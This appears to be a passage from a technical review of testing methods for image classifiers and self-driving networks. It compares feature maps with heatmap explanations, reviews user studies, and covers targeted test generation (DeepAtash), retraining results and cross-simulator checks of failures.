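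A pixel with a brightness of 0.8 and an average gradient of 0.5 therefore scores 0.4. If the blank image is black, a black pixel always scores zero because its brightness never changes. So the heatmap can mark a stroke that contributed to the network's error, but not a gap where a stroke is missing.

LIME needs only the network's inputs and outputs. It divides the image into patches, alters random patches to make variants of the image (100 in this study), and records the network's output for each variant. It then fits a simple linear formula that predicts the output based on which patches were altered, and colours each patch by its weight in the formula. For a film review, it alters words instead. Because the variants are random, the heatmap changes slightly from run to run.

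### Do maps and heatmaps group the same errors?

Zohdinasab and colleagues collected 250 images of the digit 5 that a network had misread. Only 11 came from the MNIST test set, and test generators produced the rest. They also collected 250 positive film reviews that a second network, which was 88 per cent accurate, had classified as negative. The map axes for the reviews were the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs.

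The researchers compared how the two methods grouped the errors, because a position on a map has no direct equivalent on a heatmap. The maps had one to three axes with five cells each, and errors in the same cell formed a group. For the heatmaps, a clustering algorithm grouped similar heatmaps together.

The comparison uses Gini impurity, the chance that two images drawn at random (with replacement) from one method's group belong to different groups under the other method. If a group has three images and the other method puts two of them together and the third elsewhere, the impurity is 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 4/9. If the other method keeps all three together, the impurity is 0.

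In the paper's worked example, one method makes four groups, with impurities of 0, 1/2, 4/9 and 0. The Gini similarity is 1 minus their average of 0.24, or 0.76. Starting from the other method's three groups gives impurities of 4/9, 1/2 and 4/9, and a similarity of 0.54. The researchers always keep the higher similarity.

Feature maps had an average similarity of 0.65 with Integrated Gradients and 0.64 with LIME, which the researchers consider fairly low. A group of 100 errors would score about 0.65 if the other method put 23 of them in a different group.

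Maps and heatmaps probably sort errors differently, but the score is hard to interpret because the researchers did not calculate what random groups would score. For digits, the scores for the map with only a rotation axis were all between 0.82 and 0.94, while most of the others were below 0.7. These high scores may only mean that most of the 5s leaned by a similar amount. If nine in ten were in one cell and the rest in another, random groups would score about 0.82. Single-image groups also raise the average, because they always have an impurity of 0.

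### What people chose

The survey used ten misclassified 5s and ten misclassified reviews, all selected at random. Twenty-nine software engineering researchers judged the digits and 19 judged the reviews. For each input, they saw the heatmaps and the input's values on the three map axes, then selected every explanation that seemed a possible reason for the mistake, or none.

| Explanation chosen | Digits (290 answers) | Film reviews (190 answers) |
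|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 87 (30%) | 125 (66%) |
| Feature map | 71 (24%) | 74 (39%) |
| LIME | 64 (22%) | 60 (32%) |
| None | 108 (37%) | 25 (13%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because people could choose several explanations for the same mistake. (The paper gives 31 per cent for LIME on reviews, apparently by rounding down.) Across both surveys, people rejected all three explanations in 28 per cent of cases.

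A heatmap beat the feature map most clearly on the second digit, where 23 of the 29 assessors chose Integrated Gradients and five chose the feature map. The heatmap marked pixels on the left that made the top of the 5 look round and pixels on the right that closed the circle, so people could see why the network might have classified the digit as a 9. The feature map gave values for boldness, rotation and discontinuity, none of which describes a loop. On the first digit, however, 12 assessors chose the feature map and two chose Integrated Gradients.

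The map did better on film reviews, probably because its axes were closer to the task. One positive review contained more negative than positive words, an obvious reason for a network to misclassify it. Eleven of the 19 assessors chose the map for that review, and 14 chose Integrated Gradients, which had highlighted the word "stupid".

### Complementary, or mostly unconvincing

Zohdinasab and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other. For digits, people chose the feature map in 71 answers and Integrated Gradients in 87 (30 per cent), but both in only 24. They chose at least one of the two in 134 answers (46 per cent), so a developer who has the Integrated Gradients heatmap may also benefit from the feature map.

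The small overlap is only weak evidence that each method explains some errors that the other doesn't, because people rarely chose either explanation. If the two choices had been unrelated, people would have chosen both in about 21 answers, close to the actual 24. The differences between individual digits, such as 12 votes to 2 on one and 5 to 23 on the next, are better evidence.

The digit results also support a less favourable reading. More than half the assessors chose the same explanation on only two of the ten images, and both times it was Integrated Gradients. The feature map never got more than 13 of 29 votes. On five images, "none" got more votes than any of the explanations.

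The survey's format may have put the map at a disadvantage. Assessors saw only three feature values for one image, without the failure rate of similar inputs. A heatmap, by contrast, is designed to explain a single image. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how well developers would use a whole map to find a weak region.

The results may also not apply to driving, which the study did not include. Ten images of a single digit are a very small sample, and the assessors were researchers, not engineers responsible for a product. Most importantly, they judged whether an explanation was plausible, but nobody checked whether the chosen explanations were correct or helped anyone fix the classifier.

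### Testing understanding instead of opinion

One way to test an explanation is to see whether people can predict what the network will do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) did this with 1,150 online participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Over three rounds, each person studied 15 images with the network's answers and, in most conditions, heatmaps. After each round, they predicted the network's answers for seven new images without heatmaps.

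Heatmaps helped people predict the network's answers when it was using the background to tell wolves from huskies. By the last round, people trained with Grad-CAM, the best method, predicted 84 per cent correctly, compared with 63 per cent for people trained without heatmaps. Those trained with Integrated Gradients reached 73 per cent, but the method's overall advantage was not statistically significant. Its advantage was significant in another test, on leaves from two plant families.

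In the test most like explaining a misread digit, people tried to understand why a network confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six heatmap methods helped them. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image affects the network's output, but not what about that part matters. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, people still don't know whether the network relies on the ears' width, their shape or something else. A feature map with an axis for ear width could show whether width matters.

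In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), Im, Andreas and Zhou tested people with machine learning experience on two tasks that developers face: choosing the better of two networks for detecting buses and trains, and predicting whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer. Heatmaps did not significantly improve performance on either task. Even artificial heatmaps designed to reveal the answer did not help significantly, but the study apparently had only about six people per condition, so it would have detected only large effects.

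According to the paper's abstract, the explanations also helped people describe the networks more accurately, but this was true of only one task. When choosing between networks, 42 per cent of people with artificial heatmaps noticed that one network was really detecting cars and other vehicles, compared with 17 per cent of people without heatmaps. In the blurring task, 83 per cent of people without heatmaps noticed that blurring never changed a negative answer, compared with 33 per cent of those with artificial heatmaps and 13 per cent of those with real ones. Studying the highlighted regions may have distracted people from this simple pattern.

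Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and found similarly mixed results. Of the 47 that included a comparison without explanations, 55 per cent reported a benefit, 70 per cent reported no effect on at least one measure, and 30 per cent reported harm. (One study can count in all three groups.) Heatmaps helped most consistently with detecting bugs and biases, but they did not help people understand why a network misclassified images. Müller also notes that heatmaps often raise people's trust in a system without improving their performance, so votes on which explanations seem plausible are a poor substitute for measuring performance.

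### Convincing descriptions of error groups can be wrong

Tools such as Domino find groups of similar errors, called error slices, which give people more information than a single image does. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from these slices. Fifteen computer science students looked at sets of 20 photographs in which a network had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. For each set, they described the kind of photograph they thought the network did badly on. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and some were random errors.

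For each description, the researchers then gathered up to 40 new photographs that matched it. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual for that object. They had enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
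| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. That is still encouraging for grouping errors. However, about a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's groups, and half of those based on PlaneSpot's, would have led a developer to pursue a weakness that didn't exist or was smaller than 20 points.

People could not tell whether a description was correct from how well it fitted the photographs. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all descriptions of groups from the two tools. This is probably because, as with the faces showing teeth, a group of errors mostly leaves out similar images that the network handled correctly. "Trains at dusk" could describe a group perfectly even if the network missed just as many trains in daylight.

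People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants looked at each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25 per cent of the groups from the two tools. For one group, everyone wrote that the network had trouble with broccoli on pizza, but for 30 per cent of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

A feature map partly avoids both problems because its axes fix the description in advance and its cells also count passing tests. But its dark cells still need checking on new inputs. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) recommends a similar check for error slices. Developers use automatic grouping to form hypotheses, then test each one on all the examples that fit the description. A tool called SemSlicer collects these examples.

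### How practitioners look for bugs

The most realistic of these studies is *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), by Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues. They gave 18 machine learning practitioners an hour each to decide whether a classifier for ten bird species was ready for use. The researchers had planted problems in the training data. For example, every photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other species appeared with one. The practitioners could look at heatmaps, search for features by name, and read summaries of how often the network relied on a feature such as "cactus".

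On average, they found 3.5 bugs and suitable fixes, and one or more experienced participants found seven. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers pointed everyone to four specific failures. The figures may also exclude three experienced participants who found fewer than two bugs, since the researchers left them out of their graphs. The study also had no group that worked without explanations, so it can't show how many bugs the explanations helped to find.

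Some participants wrongly assumed that whatever the heatmap highlighted in a correctly classified image was a sensible feature. One person looked at a few images, decided that the network relied too much on colour, and then looked for more images that fitted this idea instead of searching for other bugs. Most participants also overlooked cases where the network was right for the wrong reason, such as recognising hooded mergansers by the water around them. A feature map would not reveal these cases either, because a cell full of correct answers is pale whatever the network relied on. A tester would need photographs of mergansers on land to expose the problem.

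People found it especially hard to explain a single unusual error, in which the network mistook a lesser goldfinch for a hairy woodpecker. Only two people, both experienced, suggested a plausible cause. Others said they needed more examples of the same mistake. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) reports that people debugging a network also wanted to see several similar errors together. This is a good argument for feature maps and error groups, even though heatmaps got more votes for individual images in 2023.

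The practitioners rarely relied on only one type of explanation. Many formed an idea from a few heatmaps and then checked it against the summaries for the whole dataset, or did the reverse. Developers could combine a feature map with heatmaps in the same way. They could use the map to find a region with many failures and the heatmaps to examine the images inside it.

### Has anyone measured debugging success since 2024?

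Some recent evaluations still measure preferences. Four practitioners compared *HiBug2* (2025), a tool that finds error slices, with an earlier version on criteria such as how consistent the slices were and how useful they seemed for debugging. The comparison doesn't show whether the tool would help them repair a network.

The closest driving study tested a real car on a closed course. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, added a display that showed how the car's planning software classified its situation. The software receives a list of detected objects instead of camera images, so the study did not test a vision network. When the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, the safety driver blamed the cone, but the display indicated a stopped vehicle that did not exist. The researchers removed the cone,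 and the car still stopped in the same place.

The display also showed a probability of less than 1 per cent for "close to cyclist" while the car was stopping safely for one. The driver became more cautious and started the self-driving mode at lower speeds. The caution was justified, because the planning software had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate safety system had stopped the car.

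Kenny and colleagues then recreated the events online for 120 people. Those who saw the display's explanations agreed less with the driver's original, mistaken beliefs (average rating 3.37) than those who saw a generic explanation (5.46). This is not very surprising because the display's explanations pointed to a different cause. The road tests are better evidence, although they involved only one driver and measured how well that driver understood the car, not how well anyone could repair it.

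Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, came closer to measuring debugging success. They gave eight machine learning researchers and engineers a tool that lists the concepts behind an image classification and lets the user weaken or strengthen each one. In one task, text written across an image had misled the network. In the other, the network assigned women in photographs lower-status jobs than men. All eight participants corrected both errors, after an average of 2.1 attempts for the text and 1.5 for the gender bias.

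The perfect success rate mainly shows that the tasks were easy, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge, because the text and the person's gender were obvious. One participant corrected the text error by trial and error without recognising the problem. An error also counted as corrected if the network gave the right answer for just the image on the screen. Nobody tested whether the same change would help with other images or cause new errors, and there was no comparison group using a different tool.

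Before participants could adjust the concepts, those who expressed strong trust said that the explanations looked consistent and plausible. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on how the network responded to their changes. Still, no study appears to have tested whether developers given a feature map repair the same network better than developers given a plain list of failures.

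## 2023 to 2024: Generating tests for a chosen region and retraining on them

A dark cell shows where a network fails, but it may contain too few failing tests for fine-tuning. *DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) concentrates its search on a single cell chosen by the developer. It generates varied failing tests for that cell, and the developer then fine-tunes the network on them.

The researchers had in mind systems already in use. A post office might find, for example, that its digit reader receives far more thin, left-leaning 5s than its training images contained. Collecting and labelling such images by hand is slow. The researchers had no records from a working system, so they picked target cells at random from existing maps, choosing among dark cells, grey cells, and blank cells next to filled ones. The dark and grey cells had to contain fewer tests than the average cell.

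### How DeepAtash aims at a cell

For digits, the search starts with 100 images of a 5 from the MNIST test set and alters them by moving control points, as DeepHyperion does. It scores each image on its distance to the target cell, its closeness to failure, and its difference from the images already found.

The distance is the number of steps along the axes between the image's cell and the target. On each axis, the program takes the gap between the feature value and the nearest edge of the target, divides it by the target's width, and rounds up. It then adds the results. In the paper's example, the target covers 2 to 6 on the first axis and 6 to 8 on the second, and a test has the values 8 and 3. On the first axis, the test is 2 above a target that is 4 wide, and 2 ÷ 4 rounds up to 1. On the second, it is 3 below a target that is 2 wide, and 3 ÷ 2 rounds up to 2. The distance is 1 + 2 = 3.

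Searches of this kind usually score an image by how close it comes to causing a failure. The last score is the image's distance from the most similar image in the archive of results. Without it, the search could return 50 near-copies of one failure. The researchers tried measuring this distance using pixels, Integrated Gradients heatmaps, and short numerical summaries from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. The summaries worked best overall and the heatmaps worst, perhaps because computing heatmaps left less time for the search.

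These aims can conflict, so the search uses NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm also used in the earlier tests of the braking system. It ranks one image above another if the first is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. For example, an image in the target cell with a fitness of 0.1 ranks above an equally unusual image one cell away with a fitness of 0.2. If the second image had already made the classifier fail, neither would rank above the other, and the search could keep both.

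The archive holds up to 81 images from the target cell and the cells next to it. The program adds any such image until the archive is full. It then compares each new image with the worst one in the archive, which is the image furthest from the target or, if several are equally far, the one most similar to the rest. The program keeps whichever of the two is closer to the target. If the distances are equal, it keeps the image closer to failure, and if those scores are equal too, it keeps the more unusual image. A correctly classified image in the target cell can therefore replace a misclassified one in a neighboring cell. When time runs out, the program deletes every image that the classifier labels correctly.

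### Sixteen failures against 1.4

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepAtash with DeepHyperion in ten one-hour runs for each target. The table shows the average number of failures per run that fell inside the target cell, with DeepAtash's figure first.

| Axes | Dark cell | Grey cell | Blank cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity and boldness | 46.8 / 2.3 | 28.4 / 3.7 | 10.4 / 0 |
| Discontinuity and rotation | 1.2 / 2.4 | 4.7 / 1.1 | 1.7 / 0 |
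| Rotation and boldness | 15.6 / 2.7 | 6.8 / 0.1 | 28.0 / 0 |

DeepAtash found an average of about 16 on-target failures per run, compared with 1.4 for DeepHyperion. The paper describes DeepAtash as better for every combination, but in the dark cell for discontinuity and rotation it found only half as many failures as DeepHyperion.

DeepHyperion was bound to do badly in this comparison because it spreads its hour over the whole map, and the researchers counted only cells that it had filled poorly or not at all. Its zeros in the blank cells mostly reflect how the researchers chose those cells. DeepAtash's figures are more informative. It found failures in all three blank cells, so these combinations were possible but untested.

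A simpler version of the search, which tried only to get closer to the target, found about as many on-target failures as the full version (17.2 against 16.0) but fewer in the neighbouring cells. For digits, aiming at the cell apparently accounted for most of the on-target failures that the full version found.

### Retraining the digit classifier

The researchers added half of the generated images to the original training set, trained the classifier for six more passes through the data, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on this held-out half rose from 0 to between 99.02 and 99.92 per cent, depending on the axes. On the ordinary MNIST test set, it rose from 99.11 per cent to about 99.23, or roughly 12 fewer errors in 10,000 images. (The study trained its own copy of the classifier, which is why it didn't start at 99.8 per cent.)

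The held-out result has two weaknesses. Every generated image is a 5, so the classifier could improve by answering "5" more readily. The ordinary test set rules out an indiscriminate shift toward "5", because the classifier would then have misread other digits. The training and held-out halves may also contain altered copies of the same original image, which would make the held-out half easier to classify.

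Overlap with the test set could by itself explain the classifier's 12 extra correct answers on ordinary images. The program made the generated images from 5s in that test set and kept each one within a Euclidean distance of 2 from its original, so fine-tuning gave the classifier near-copies of test images along with the right answers. The additional training could also explain the gain, since the researchers did not train a comparison network for six more passes without the generated images.

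### Why the same search failed for driving

In 2024 Zohdinasab and colleagues used DeepAtash to target three cells on the driving maps. In 60 runs of ten hours each, it produced no failing roads in or next to a target cell.

The researchers blame slow simulation, since the program has to run a whole drive to score one road. If an axis of the map measures the car's behaviour, the program also can't assign the road to a cell until the car has driven it. In ten hours, the search completed only 105 to 133 rounds on average, depending on the target and the search method.

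Their solution, DeepAtash-LR, adds a surrogate model, a cheap predictor of a drive's outcome. "LR" stands for linear regression, which predicts a value with a formula of this kind:

predicted value = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

The x values describe the road's shape, and the β values are weights. The program chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors on the roads it has already simulated. It fits separate formulas for lateral position, steering variation and fitness. It doesn't need to predict curvature or turn count because it can calculate them from the road's layout.

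At first, the search simulates every road to collect data for these formulas. After that, it simulates a road only if the formulas place it in or next to the target cell, and it uses the simulated result to decide whether to add the road to the archive. A wrong prediction can therefore waste a simulation or make the search overlook a useful road, but it can't add a false failure. The program never refits the formulas with later results.

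The researchers trained linear regression and small neural networks on two hours of simulations and tested them on 40 random roads. For lateral position, the linear formula was off by 2.1 on average and the neural network by 26.1. On the earlier map with cells 2.16 wide, an error of 2.1 is about one cell. The neural network was better at predicting closeness to failure, with an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.31 for the linear formula. The researchers suggest that the relationship between a road's shape and the car's behaviour is roughly linear. The small amount of training data would also favour a linear formula, because it has fewer weights to learn.

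### The "60 times" figure

The next table shows on-target failures per ten-hour run, with DeepAtash-LR first and DeepHyperion-CS, the improved map-filling tool, second.

| Axes | Dark cell | Grey cell | Blank cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature and lateral position | 5.3 / 0.1 | 4.6 / 0.1 | 4.7 / 0 |
| Curvature and turn count | 6.4 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.1 | 7.2 / 0 |
| Turn count and steering variation | no dark cells on this map | 1.7 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 |

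Zohdinasab and colleagues give averages of 3.62 for DeepAtash-LR and 0.06 for DeepHyperion-CS, and conclude that DeepAtash-LR generated "60 times more" failures for the selected targets. (DeepAtash-LR's eight figures in the table average 3.83.) The ratio depends on a very small number of DeepHyperion-CS failures. An average of 0.1 means one failing road in ten runs, so DeepHyperion-CS found five such roads across all eight cells. With four, the ratio would have been about 77. As with the digits, the researchers had also chosen cells that the map-filling tool had rarely or never reached.

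In ten hours of simulation, a developer gets about four failing roads of the chosen kind. The archive held only ten roads, so no run could have returned more than ten.

The zero in the bottom right corner could mean either that no road reached the cell or that the car completed every road that did, because the counts include only failures. DeepAtash-LR found an average of two failing roads per run next to that cell.

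The surrogate model may not fully explain the improvement. For the dark cell of curvature and turn count, it raised the number of search rounds from 133 to 183, yet on-target failures rose from 0 to 6.4. Checking whether a road belongs in that cell doesn't require a simulation. DeepHyperion-CS also works without a surrogate, and in the same ten hours it found an average of 1.5 failures in or next to the cell. The original DeepAtash, which was targeting this cell, thus did worse on it than DeepHyperion-CS, which doesn't target any cell. The paper doesn't explain this, but part of the reason may be how the researchers adapted the original search to roads.

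*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) saves simulation time without a surrogate by looking for near misses in drives that ended safely. The method reruns only the seconds around each near miss, with small changes such as a different model of car in the other lane. This exposed 129 per cent more failures than choosing the moments at random. The method doesn't need a feature map, but a developer can't use it to request failures on a particular kind of road.

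### Retraining the car

To repair the steering network, Zohdinasab and colleagues added 80 per cent of the generated roads to its original training data and trained it for 20 more passes. They tested it on the other 20 per cent and on ten ordinary random roads.

| Axes of the target cells | Success on held-out failing roads | Success on ordinary roads | Average steering error on held-out failing roads |
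|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature and lateral position | 0 → 0.75 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.104 → 0.080 |
| Curvature and turn count | 0 → 0.57 | 1.00 → 0.93 | 0.150 → 0.103 |
| Turn count and steering variation | 0 → 0.58 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.122 → 0.101 |

A developer who relied on steering error, which is measured in offline tests, would have misjudged which repair worked best. The version of the network repaired for curvature and turn count had the largest fall in error, 32 per cent, but the lowest final success rate. Its error also fell on the ordinary roads, although after the repair the car left its lane in 7 per cent of the drives there.

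The drop from 1.00 to 0.93 was not statistically significant, but ten roads are too few to rule out a real decline. A car that fails on a quarter of ordinary roads would still complete all ten about 6 per cent of the time.

The held-out failing roads came from the same search and the same simulator as the training roads, with the same asphalt, grass and clear weather. Success on them doesn't show that the car could handle sharp bends on real roads, or even in another simulator. The paper also doesn't report a new search of the target cells after retraining, so they might still contain many other roads on which the network fails.

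Some of the rise from 0 might have happened without any repair. The researchers had kept only roads on which this network failed, and a slightly different network may fail on different roads. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured this effect with two versions of DAVE-2 saved at different points in one training run. They collected starting positions, directions and speeds from which one version left its lane, then had the other version drive from the same starting conditions. The other version stayed in its lane 54 per cent of the time, and 62 per cent when the roles were swapped, although neither version had trained on the other's failures.

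Those starting points lay right at the border of failure, so they were probably easier to drive than a typical failing road. The success rate of 57 to 75 per cent may still reflect a real repair, but measuring how much of it came from the generated roads would have required a second network with the same amount of extra training and none of those roads.

Later studies have tested whether such gains carry over to other kinds of tests. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), fine-tuning a driving planner on generated scenarios lowered its failure rate by 2.8 percentage points on new scenarios from the same generator and by 1.9 points on scenarios from a different one. In *LaWanle* (2026), fine-tuning helped a driving network recover from sideways pushes that the testers injected, but slightly lowered its score on undisturbed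 turns in another simulator.

### Would any failures have done?

Neither DeepAtash paper compares fine-tuning on failures from a chosen cell with fine-tuning on the same number of failures from anywhere on the map. Their results therefore suggest that fine-tuning on failures helps, but don't show whether choosing a cell adds to the benefit.

Retraining on failures found without a feature map can also improve a network. Biagiola and Tonella's tool GenBo keeps the road fixed and varies the car's starting position, direction and speed until the car begins to fail. The simulator's autopilot then drives from those starting conditions to supply the correct steering angles. Retraining raised one version of DAVE-2's average success rate on eight other tracks from 8.75 to 32.76 per cent, and another's from 18.75 to 32.50 per cent. These tracks are a fairer test than the held-out roads in the 2024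 study because the search for failures did not select them. However, they were all variants of the training track, and each retrained version almost never completed four of the eight.

Retraining on failures from a simpler search produced no significant improvement. On one track, it cut the better version's success rate from 56 per cent to almost zero, and a check on ten ordinary roads could miss a drop like that. The simpler search had found about one failure per run and GenBo five or six, so the amount of new data may matter more here than its kind.

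Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Failures to Fixes*, compared targeted and random training data. Their program, SERA, uses a language model to read the log of a system's failures and choose existing driving scenarios that resemble those failures in weather, time of day, location and traffic. The table shows the driving scores (higher is better) of three camera-based networks on a simulated benchmark.

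| Training scenarios | UniAD | VAD | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 33.64 | 34.21 | 31.78 |
| Random | 32.20 | 32.85 | 29.90 |
| Matched to the failures | 33.25 | 33.90 | 30.90 |
| Matched, then revised for variety and coverage | 35.10 | 35.64 | 33.03 |

Choosing scenarios to match the failures worked better than choosing them at random, but still left all three networks slightly worse than before. The networks improved only when the language model also revised the selection to remove near-duplicates and cover missed failures. This supports rewarding variety, as DeepAtash does, although the differences are only one to three points.

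### A map that sets the training mix

Two years after DeepAtash-LR, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) came closest to making the missing comparison, in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They retrained driving networks for scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind another vehicle. Their failure map has a single axis, the time left before a collision when the pedestrian comes into view, with four cells covering 1.10 to 2.00 seconds.

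After each round of training, the researchers test the network again, update the map, and give each cell a share of the next round's training scenes in proportion to its failure rate. For example, if the four rates were 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the cells would receive 200, 100, 67 and 33 of the next 400 scenes. Every cell is guaranteed a small minimum so that none is left out.

They compared this with other ways of dividing the scenes, keeping the network (ReCogDrive), the first round and the total amount of training the same. The scores come from 200 test scenes that were not used in these decisions.

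| Training | Collision-free rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.390 |
| First round, equal shares for all cells | 0.667 |
| Further rounds, random scenes | about 0.69 |
| Further rounds, equal shares | 0.691 |
| Further rounds, shares from the first map | 0.723 |
| Further rounds, shares from an updated map | 0.751 |

Using the map and updating it both helped, but the largest gain by far came from the first round, before the map had any influence. Targeting then added about six points to what untargeted training achieved. Even the untargeted scenes were quite specific, since they all contained a hidden pedestrian. The result may also not apply to a grid of 625 cells, where most failure rates would be estimated from very few tests.

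Luo and colleagues also found that a repair can look much better than it is. Each of their training scenes has a matching scene without the pedestrian. When they left the matching scenes out, the collision-free rate rose to 0.944, but only because the network had learned to hold the car back whether or not anyone was there. Its progress score in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 0.669 to 0.224. The 2024 lane-keeping study has no equivalent of these matching scenes. Testing the repaired car on roads that it used to complete, but that closely resemble the ones it failed on, would show whether the repair had caused new failures.

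Offline scores were misleading in this study too. Retraining another network, AutoVLA, raised the collision-free rate of its planned paths from 0.261 to 0.579, but it also raised the network's collision rate when driving in the simulator from 0.356 to 0.749. That rate fell to 0.123 only after further training on situations from the network's own driving.

They also tested three versions of ReCogDrive in a real car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original passed safely in one of five trials, and the version retrained on the generated scenes did so in four. A third version, trained further on its own simulated driving, passed safely in two of five, although its safe-passing rate in the simulator was twice that of the second version (0.859 against 0.429).

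## 2023 to 2026: Checking whether a failing region is real and what remains untested

A dark cell doesn't always mean the network has a weakness. The simulated car may handle differently from the real one, so the failure exists only in that simulator. The run may not be repeatable, so the car could pass on the same road next time. Or the test may be invalid because it requires something no car could reasonably do. Retraining the network on such failures would waste effort and might make its ordinary driving worse.

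In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), a lane-keeping network drove the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car failed the test by leaving its lane in BeamNG and in the simulator for Donkey Car, a small self-driving model car, but it passed in Udacity's simulator.

### Merging the maps from two simulators

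In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco, Riccio and Tonella suggest testing in two general-purpose simulators, which they call digital siblings, and trusting the failures that occur in both. They intend this for companies that lack a digital twin, a faithful software copy of one particular vehicle. Building a digital twin can take up to five years.

The siblings in their study were BeamNG, which models how the car's body deforms, and Udacity's simulator, which treats the body as rigid. The researchers tested DAVE-2 along with Chauffeur and Epoch, two of the networks from the Udacity competition. Each network had one version that drove with plain simulator images and another that drove with images a generative network had altered to resemble photographs of a real track for model cars.

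DeepHyperion filled a map of turn count and curvature in each simulator separately. The researchers then combined the two maps:

1. They ran every road from the BeamNG map in Udacity, and every road from the Udacity map in BeamNG.
2. They drew one map per simulator with all the roads on it. The two maps had the same roads in the same cells and differed only in the outcomes.
3. They calculated each cell's misbehaviour probability in each simulator and multiplied the two values.

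If eight of a cell's ten roads fail in BeamNG and five fail in Udacity, the merged value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If all the failures come from one simulator, the merged value is 0.

Multiplication is a strict rule, since a cell with a value of 0.85 in both simulators gets 0.72, which is below the usual threshold of 0.8 for counting as dark. The product also does not depend on which roads failed. If five of ten roads fail in each simulator, the product is 0.25 whether the same five fail in both, which is half the roads, or no road fails in both. The researchers had run every road in both simulators, so they could have counted the roads that failed twice.

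### How well the merged map predicted a third simulator

To check the merged maps, Biagiola and colleagues reran all the roads in the Donkey Car simulator, which stood in for a physical 1:16-scale electric car. Earlier research had found that, for three networks, the distribution of steering angles in this simulator was statistically indistinguishable from that on the physical car. This gives some reason to trust the simulator, but similar steering angles overall don't guarantee failures on the same roads, and Biagiola and colleagues did not test the networks on the physical car.

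The table shows how closely each map's failure rates correlated with those in the Donkey Car simulator.

| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, plain | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, plain | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch, plain | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DAVE-2, photo-like | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

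The merged map had the highest correlation in four of the six cases, although the margin was only 0.005 for Chauffeur with photo-like images. The researchers also tested how well each map predicted which cells would contain at least one failure in the third simulator. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect predictions and would be roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for guesses here. The merged maps averaged 0.60, the BeamNG maps 0.58 and the Udacity maps 0.50.

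Merging therefore gains little over using BeamNG alone, but more over using Udacity alone. Its main benefit is protection against relying on the worse simulator, since a developer without a digital twin cannot tell which one that is.

All the maps did worse with photo-like images. The networks using those images completed 95 per cent of 25 random roads in the third simulator, compared with 69 per cent for the others, so there were probably fewer failures to predict. The merged maps for these networks had an average correlation of 0.44 with failure rates in the third simulator, so they accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

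Two cells on DAVE-2's maps show how the method works. Roads with three turns and a curvature of 0.25 caused failures in Udacity but none in BeamNG, so their merged value was 0. The car also completed all of them in the third simulator. On roads with one turn and a curvature of 0.23, the car failed every time in both Udacity and BeamNG, giving the cell a value of 1.00 in each. It failed only half the time in the third simulator, where the cell was grey.

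Steering errors on recorded images suggest why combining simulators can help. With photo-like images, DAVE-2 made smaller errors in BeamNG than in the Donkey Car simulator, which was the target, and larger errors in Udacity, so the combined errors were closer to the target than either set alone. The paper reports that the combination came closest in five of six cases, but the distances in its table show this in four.

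The researchers also mapped near misses, measured by the car's greatest distance from the lane centre. In each cell, they kept the smaller of the two simulators' values. These maps predicted the cells with failures slightly better than the merged failure rates did, with an average score of 0.66. A car that only drifts towards the edge of its lane in one simulator may well cross that edge in another.

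### MultiSim: rerunning the failures from each cell

With digital siblings, each search uses only one simulator, so it can spend hours refining roads on which the car fails only in that simulator. Sorokin and colleagues avoid this with MultiSim, which runs every new road in two simulators during the search. It favours roads on which the car strays far from the lane centre in both simulators and by similar amounts, as well as roads that differ from those already in its archive.

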